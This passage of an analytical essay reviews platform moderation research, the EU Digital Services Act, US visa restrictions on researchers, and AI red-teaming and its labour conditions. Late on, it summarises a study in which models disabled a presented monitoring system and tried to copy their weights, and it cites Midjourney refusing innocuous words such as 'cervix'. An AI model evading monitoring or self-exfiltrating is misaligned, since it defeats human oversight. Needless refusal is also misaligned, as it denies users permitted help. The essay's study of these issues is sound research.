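Their most ambitious proposal is that regulators should recognise platforms as something like public utilities, since people depend on them daily and often have no real alternative. They admit that this would be a "gigantic step", because even electricity and telephone companies have shed many of their public duties. They do not say which duties platforms should take on. The choice matters because a utility usually has to serve everyone on equal terms, while moderation partly consists of refusing to. Texas imposed a duty of this kind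 in 2021 with a law that called large platforms common carriers and barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. A more modest version would only require a company to give reasons and hear an appeal when it cuts someone off. That would have helped the suspended users whom Sarah Myers West interviewed, without obliging Facebook to carry harassment.

### The Digital Services Act

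The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers online platforms in general, but its heaviest duties apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use every month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that these services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or human rights. They must also submit to independent audits, publish a repository of their advertising, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises them and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Smaller platforms have fewer duties and answer to national authorities.

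The Act therefore bases duties on size, as Gillespie and Aufderheide wanted, but less on purpose. The duties for the largest services apply to Pornhub, the fashion retailer Zalando and, since August 2026, Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, explained in a September 2026 lecture that the Act has no category for very large AI services, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Fast-growing start-ups, which worried Ysabel Gerrard, are also exempt from these duties until they reach the threshold of 45 million European users.

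The Commission issued its first decision against a company in December 2025, when it fined X roughly $140 million for breaking transparency rules. In July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products, according to Chávarri's *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (2026). Another marketplace, Temu, received a €200 million fine and later won approval for its plan to comply, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). In November the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted changes to the app's main feed.

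On 3 December the European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites as part of the evidence that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this, but the case shows that a regulator can compare several years of company reports and ask why nothing has improved, a use for them that the 2020 article did not consider.

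### Whether the new disclosures are usable evidence

The Act also requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain each removal or restriction to the user and send the explanation to a public database that the Commission runs. Each entry lists the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, and how the platform used software in the decision.

This is far more detailed than a quarterly total, and researchers can use it to compare how much different companies automate. However, the companies write the entries themselves, and the database does not include the posts. If a platform deleted everything that the program in the earlier illustration flagged, the database would list every deletion, but nobody could tell from it that more than half were mistakes. The database would also omit the violations that the program missed.

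The annual risk assessments have a similar weakness. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that they do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but the figure is hard to interpret because it was unclear whether that was all of the synthetic video on the service. The audits can be more revealing because outsiders write them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

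Article 40 of the Act comes closest to the protected sharing that Gillespie and Aufderheide proposed. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public. For internal data, they need approval as "vetted researchers" from a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European base there. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study a systemic risk in the EU. The regulator therefore performs some of an ethics board's functions, but it also decides whether the research serves the Act's purposes.

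The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team's application, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team learned in February, after about 80 working days, that its application had failed on five of seven counts, including proof of its independence and of its data security. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May and none had obtained data, though a Commission official said the process was improving. In mid-September Weller said that regulators had still not approved any request for internal data.

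A slow first year does not prove that the system has failed, since regulators were handling the first applications under new rules and cautious approval may be better than a leak of private messages. But some of the obstacles are part of the law's design. Researchers can request data only from services above the size threshold, and they must apply separately for each platform. The size threshold steers them back to the largest platforms, a focus that the 2020 article criticised. Separate applications also make it laborious to study what happens to someone banned by several companies at once, and the law gives no access to the decisions of web hosts or payment firms.

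The meaning of "data" is also in dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because the Act never defines the word, companies can interpret it narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous figures. Such figures would suit a study of how many posts a company removes, but not a study of how its staff decide hard cases. Platforms have also objected that researchers might mishandle sensitive data. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data.

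Britain has gone less far on data access. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 grew out of the duty-of-care plan that Gerrard discussed, and lets the regulator Ofcom fine companies that fail to protect users. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, argues that researchers in the UK still lack the data to judge whether such protections work. Platforms were also reducing voluntary access while governments were passing laws that would need to be evaluated. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later.

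### Resemblance and influence

The 2020 agenda is unlikely to have influenced the Digital Services Act, although the two are closely similar. The Commission's public consultation closed in September 2020, the article appeared on 21 October, and the Commission published its proposal, which already included access for vetted researchers, on 15 December. In the detailed access rules it adopted in 2025, the Commission described them as building on companies' earlier voluntary arrangements. Weller credits colleagues who lobbied for access over many years. This is evidence that researchers as a group influenced the law, and some contributors to the article may have been among them, but it does not show that the article did. The contributors were probably describing ideas that scholars and officials already shared.

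### The case against such rules

Critics argue that these laws burden speech. A company that may lose 6% of its turnover for leaving up illegal material has a reason to delete anything doubtful, and a phrase as broad as "negative effects on civic discourse" could reach lawful opinions. The Act tries to correct for this by treating harm to fundamental rights as a risk in itself and by giving users a right of appeal. The commitments described in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission, 2026) include better ways to challenge Meta's decisions, so the Commission has enforced that side of the law too. The fines on X and AliExpress concerned transparency and unsafe goods, not a failure to remove opinions. But fines do not show whether companies are quietly deleting more posts to avoid trouble. To find out, researchers would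 need to compare lawful posts removed in Europe with similar posts left up elsewhere, which requires data they cannot yet get.

The other objection, a warning from Gillespie and Aufderheide, is that such rules favour large companies. The EU's size threshold makes this less likely, and the companies that have gone to court over the burden are the bigger ones. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designation as very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed. These cases do not show how the rules affect small firms, which have less money for lawsuits and may close or leave the market instead. Figures on closures and compliance costs before and after the Act would be better evidence.

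### Visa restrictions on researchers and moderators

The American government has taken the speech objection furthest. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials "responsible for censorship" of protected expression in the United States. That December, the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. If they had, officers were to seek grounds for refusal.

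The fine on X came the same month. Rubio called it an attack on American platforms and the American people, and on 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about penalties under European law. The other four, who held no public office, were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier.

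The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. It said that some members who were not US citizens had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country, and that it had suspended its in-person events there. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found these accounts sufficient at this stage, and on 14 July it suspended the policy while the case continues. It held that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it penalises research, reporting and advocacy based on viewpoint.

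The ruling is too narrow to count as a victory for content moderation. The court did not decide whether any individual visa refusal or deportation was lawful, and it left the government free to act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. It also took no side in the underlying disagreement, observing that one person's content moderation is another's censorship. On 4 November, the court granted a request to clarify what the suspension covers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition.

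Gillespie and Aufderheide wrote about access as a struggle with companies and did not discuss whether a government might punish people for doing the research. Gorwa's triangle fits these events better, since one state acted against civil society groups in response to another state's action against a company. The dispute may also affect who uses Article 40. Applicants do not have to live in the EU, so a foreign scholar at an American university could request TikTok's internal data on disinformation. If the US government eventually wins the case, that request could count against the scholar's next visa application.

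## Later agendas: independence from industry and the study of AI red-teaming

Article 40 treats data access as something researchers lack and the law can provide. Gillespie had already raised a different concern, that researchers may end up answering the companies' questions instead of their own. In *The Fact of Content Moderation*, Gillespie (2023) told other social scientists that they need not solve the industry's problems, "at least not on the terms in which they offer them".

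### Whose problems researchers solve

The argument is that academics, who use these platforms too, feel an urgent need to help when harassment or election lies are in the news. Companies under scrutiny want to work with researchers as a sign of good faith, so they fund projects and talk junior scholars into unpaid advisory roles. The quickest way to be useful is to accept the problem as the company describes it. A company might ask how to detect harassment more cheaply, and a scholar can answer well without asking why the company's feed rewards harassers. Gillespie thinks this kind of research has drawn attention away from work on labour, inequality and other ways of moderating. He compares it to the "administrative mentality" that the sociologist Todd Gitlin found in mass-media research in 1978.

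Gillespie supports scholars' demands for data but describes access as "not a wall, but a gate". A company can choose the few researchers it lets in, and they have something to lose if their findings embarrass it. He adds that a company can capture even researchers who have no access, if they adopt its definition of the problem.

Gillespie would rather have scholars study "the fact of" moderation, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell's essay on television. A judge in Texas may want less moderation and a feminist harassed by trolls may want more, but both assume that some apparatus exists to do it. That apparatus includes a new labour force, new government agencies, and the charities and fact-checkers that lend companies their authority. It also includes Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions. He describes the board as Facebook "extruding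 out a part of itself so as to partner with it". A study of whether the board decides cases well would miss how its existence affects Facebook's standing. Gillespie tests for lasting importance by asking what would still matter if every social media platform disappeared.

The 2020 article by Gillespie and colleagues had a more practical aim, "to contribute to informed policymaking". The two are compatible in principle, because a legislature can define a problem differently from the companies it regulates, as in the proposal to treat platforms as public utilities. But Gillespie and colleagues also called for protected data sharing in their conclusion, which creates the gate that the commentary warns about. And a legislator who has to vote on a bill this year cannot use an answer that must wait, as the commentary puts it, until "our current institutional commitments have shifted".

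Standing aside also has a drawback that Gillespie says little about. Someone whose account a company wrongly suspended needs a working appeal now, regardless of who defined the problem. Gillespie also claims that industry-friendly research "crowds out" critical, feminist and postcolonial work, but he doesn't support this with a count of papers or grants, which would be feasible.

Gillespie works for Microsoft, and he admits that this makes his advice "odd, maybe problematic". He draws a salary from a technology company while telling other researchers, many of them in less secure jobs, to be wary of the industry's money. His employment does not refute his argument, but disclosing it does not remove the problem, because capture, as he describes it, works through the questions people fail to ask. He did choose Microsoft's dealings with Gab as an example in 2020, but he described them more mildly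 than the company's own statement did.

### From moderation to red-teaming

Gillespie next applied the lessons of moderation to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. In *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024), written with Ryland Shaw, Mary L. Gray and Jina Suh, all then at Microsoft Research, he asked computer scientists and social scientists to study red-teaming together. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it.

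In red-teaming for generative AI, testers try to make a model produce something harmful or wrong before a user does. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) divides most such exercises into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to elicit bad behaviour, and use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. For example, a tester might pose as someone with a history of eating disorders, ask for dieting advice, and check whether the model's answer would be dangerous for that person.

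The essay first appeared in December 2024. The authors revised it in January 2026, and *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large computing society, published it in February as *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical Problem*. The three research areas stayed the same: whose values define harm, who does the work, and how it affects them. The authors had originally described President Biden's executive order on AI, which relied on red-team results, as current policy, and they updated the essay to note its repeal. They also added a warning that the American political climate might lead companies to disclose even less.

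The essay presents no new data. The authors argue from earlier studies, company documents and press reports, and they add in the published version that they used no information internal to Microsoft. This protects their employer's secrets, but it also means that the four of them tell readers nothing about how Microsoft's own AI red team works. They also complain that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams.

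### Whose idea of harm

Early social media companies had their own engineers decide what was harmful, often by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". The engineers recognised some harms at once but underestimated those that women, ethnic minorities and sexual minorities faced. The essay warns that AI companies could repeat this mistake. Red teams started work while designers were still unsure which harms to test for. OpenAI said it began with "an initial hypothesis" about where the risks were highest and adjusted it along the way.

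OpenAI's method is reasonable as engineering, since any tester has to begin with a guess. But the guess comes from inside the company, and the people it overlooks have no chance to correct it. Too much caution can also be a mistake. Gahntz (2023) reports in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that the image generator Midjourney once refused any prompt containing words such as "cervix" to prevent sexualised pictures. A red team that looks only for offensive images would count those refusals as a success.

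Some harms are visible only across many outputs. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, gave three widely available tools prompts designed to reveal what they present as normal, and repeated each prompt to see how much the results varied. The tools mostly produced conventional identities and stories, with only narrow variety. If a tool writes twenty love stories and every couple is a man and a woman, a red-teamer who judges each story separately will find nothing to report, because no single story is objectionable. The results describe tools from 2024 or earlier, but the method of repeating a prompt and looking for what is missing would work on any model.

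The essay's ranking of harms is less well supported. In the conclusion, the authors write that plenty of red-teaming is more concerned with "ungrounded existential risks" than with current ones. They made almost the same claim in the first version. They cite nothing for it, and they describe none of their examples of red-teaming as a search for existential risk. Most of the categories they list, such as hate speech, self-harm and child abuse, would be familiar to any platform moderator.

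Some tests for large-scale harm also have little to do with human extinction. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes earlier testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to national security concerns. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent could cause many deaths without endangering humanity as a whole.

AI safety researchers have also tried to test directly for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The month the essay first appeared, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave models a goal, along with files suggesting that the developers would obstruct it. Some models disabled what was presented as a monitoring system, or tried to copy files presented as their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to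 another server. The scenarios were artificial, and many instructions pushed the models to pursue the goal above all else, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they are observations of what models did, so "ungrounded" is too strong a word for this kind of testing.

A better form of the complaint is that a company may neglect people its product is already hurting if it spends most of its testers' limited time on remote dangers. Researchers could examine this by asking companies how much time and money they devote to each type of risk.

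### Who does the work

Employees who red-team usually have secure jobs and understand the models. But they may not be able to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find, and their employers seldom reward knowledge of other languages, cultures or law. Companies sometimes bring in outsiders. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and trust and safety, before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *Communications of the ACM*, companies often offer outside partners prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities instead of money.

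Companies also send red-teaming work to outside vendors, often overseas, where labour is cheaper and workers have less protection. An early Anthropic project used several hundred untrained crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" and then judge how harmful the answers were. Other red-teamers are volunteers. At the 2023 DEFCON hacking conference, more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, tried to provoke the largest language models. Events like this bring in people whom a company team would lack, but the essay points out that asking members of marginalised groups to relive their mistreatment for a company's benefit can become exploitative. The company can also ignore what participants find.

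The essay describes which arrangements exist but gives no wages, contracts or headcounts, so readers can't tell how common each one is. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that a red team should examine the conditions in which a company builds a model and people use it, as well as the model's answers. For example, prompting might reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but only an inquiry into the company would reveal that nobody there had the authority to delay its release.

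### What the work costs

Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and secondary traumatic stress, which can result from repeated exposure to other people's trauma. According to the essay, red-teamers are likely to face similar risks, because a team that does its job well produces more disturbing material for its members to read. The essay also describes a risk of "moral injury", the distress people feel after violating their own moral code, since red-teamers may spend the day thinking like a sex trafficker or a racist. One told the Boston Globe that the job's motto would be "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

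Gillespie and his co-authors acknowledge that there is little empirical research on this. The published version cites one study, also co-written by Gray and Suh, in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological challenges. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle, Suh and others, argues that red-teaming carries its own risks because testers have to play malicious characters when they interact with the system. It looks to actors, therapists and conflict photographers for ways to cope with comparable demands. These are sensible sources of ideas, but the paper does not measure how many red-teamers are unwell or whether any of the remedies help them.

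Employers can warn people about material, let them opt out or choose topics, and encourage breaks. Many companies also offer counselling, but workers may not use it if they fear for their jobs or cannot spare the time. Nobody used the on-call therapists at DEFCON, and organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. The essay argues that people may need help and not ask for it. It describes support from colleagues as one of the most effective protections, though this conclusion comes from research on moderators, and a crowdworker alone at home may have no colleagues to talk to.

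### Where the comparison with moderators fails

Moderators judge what users have posted, while red-teamers provoke a model into producing new material. The evidence about moderators therefore applies better to the effects of exposure on red-teamers than to moral injury. Reading a description of abuse may be equally upsetting whoever wrote it, but only the red-teamer has prompted the model to write it. However, a racist answer in a private test has no victim, and a tester who knows this may feel no guilt. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing symptoms over time in red-teamers and moderators who see similar material under similar working conditions.

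The difference also matters for free expression. Deleting a post silences a person, whereas blocking an AI output mainly affects the user who asked for it. As Gahntz notes, software composes the output even when a human prompts it. But a moderator usually decides one case, while a red team's findings can change a model's outputs for all users. The argument about whose values count is therefore stronger for red-teaming than for individual moderation decisions, and is closer to the one over who writes a platform's rules.

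A company also has more control over red-teamers' exposure than over content moderators', which depends on how many violent videos users upload. The company decides how many attacks red-teamers try, who reads the results, and when to stop, so it has less excuse for leaving them unprotected.

### Automation and a network of scholars

Automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another, could spare people much of this work. The essay calls the belief that automation will soon replace the workers "wrong", citing twenty years of human moderation as evidence that the labour will last. Meta's rapid move to language models has since made that precedent weaker evidence. The essay's fallback argument is stronger, because people are doing the work now and their conditions deserve study however long the jobs last.

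The published version adds that "leading AI safety researchers" consider the human element permanently necessary. It cites a 2025 paper on testing 100 generative AI products, but does not mention in the text that the researchers were Microsoft's own. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's team relied on people to assess content that neither the team nor language models could evaluate. The team also said that models trained mainly on English might miss risks in other languages and cultures, and that some questions call for emotional intelligence. The team was describing its experience with the models it had and did not measure human testing against automated testing, so its account cannot establish that people will always be necessary.

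Later work has looked for a division of labour between humans and automation. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues write about automation as support for human testers, much as Gillespie and Aufderheide had wanted software to help moderators. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop at the human-computer interaction conference CHI on increasing the scale of red-teaming while protecting testers' expertise and well-being. Their ideas included shared libraries of scenarios, prompts that help testers play a role, and ways to calibrate automated tests.

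The workshop brings together people from universities, industry and non-profit organisations, making it a small example of what the essay mainly calls for, "a coordinated network of scholars". The authors believe that moderation researchers criticised the industry well but might have changed more if they had organised. In 2024 they blamed the lack of a network for missed opportunities, and by 2026 they had qualified that claim with "perhaps". This caution is justified because companies also had commercial reasons to ignore their critics. Still, an organised group can do things that a single scholar cannot, as the Coalition for Independent Technology Research showed when it took the US government to court.

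Gillespie's 2023 commentary suggests a difficulty for any such network. A network that includes companies' own testers gains knowledge that outsiders lack, but it may also adopt the companies' definition of a good test. The CHI workshop's organisers include Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, who co-wrote Microsoft's paper on its 100 products. The essay takes a middle position. It is meant both to challenge how companies organise red-teaming and to point them towards "more sustainable alternatives".

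### One field or two

In *Restricting Platform Creep* (2026), Chinmayi Arun of Yale Law School argues that research on social media governance and research on AI should become one field. Arun observes that legal debate about AI focuses on products such as harmful chatbots, while social media law is still based on the assumption that people run the platforms. But the two industries overlap, because only a few firms have the data and computing power to build widely used models.

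She uses "platform creep" to describe the growth of these firms' power in three areas. They use algorithms and AI to control more of how people communicate and associate. They influence the press, universities and the digital infrastructure of knowledge. They also shape the law and the debate about whether to regulate them. In her view, rules that ignore any of the three tend to fail. Competition law can reduce one firm's power without changing the industry's practices, and platform regulation can change those practices without reducing the industry's political influence.

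Her second area includes the capture of researchers that worried Gillespie, and her third overlaps with Gorwa's questions about lobbying. The idea is so broad that it is hard to test, because almost any law leaves out some part of the problem and a critic can blame the law's failure on that omission. Her case for joining the fields does not depend on this claim. Europe's trouble finding a legal category for ChatGPT helps support joining them. Also, when a language model removes an Arabic post by mistake, the cause may be a moderation rule or an Arabic test that the red team never ran, and a researcher who studies only moderation or only red-teaming could easily miss it.
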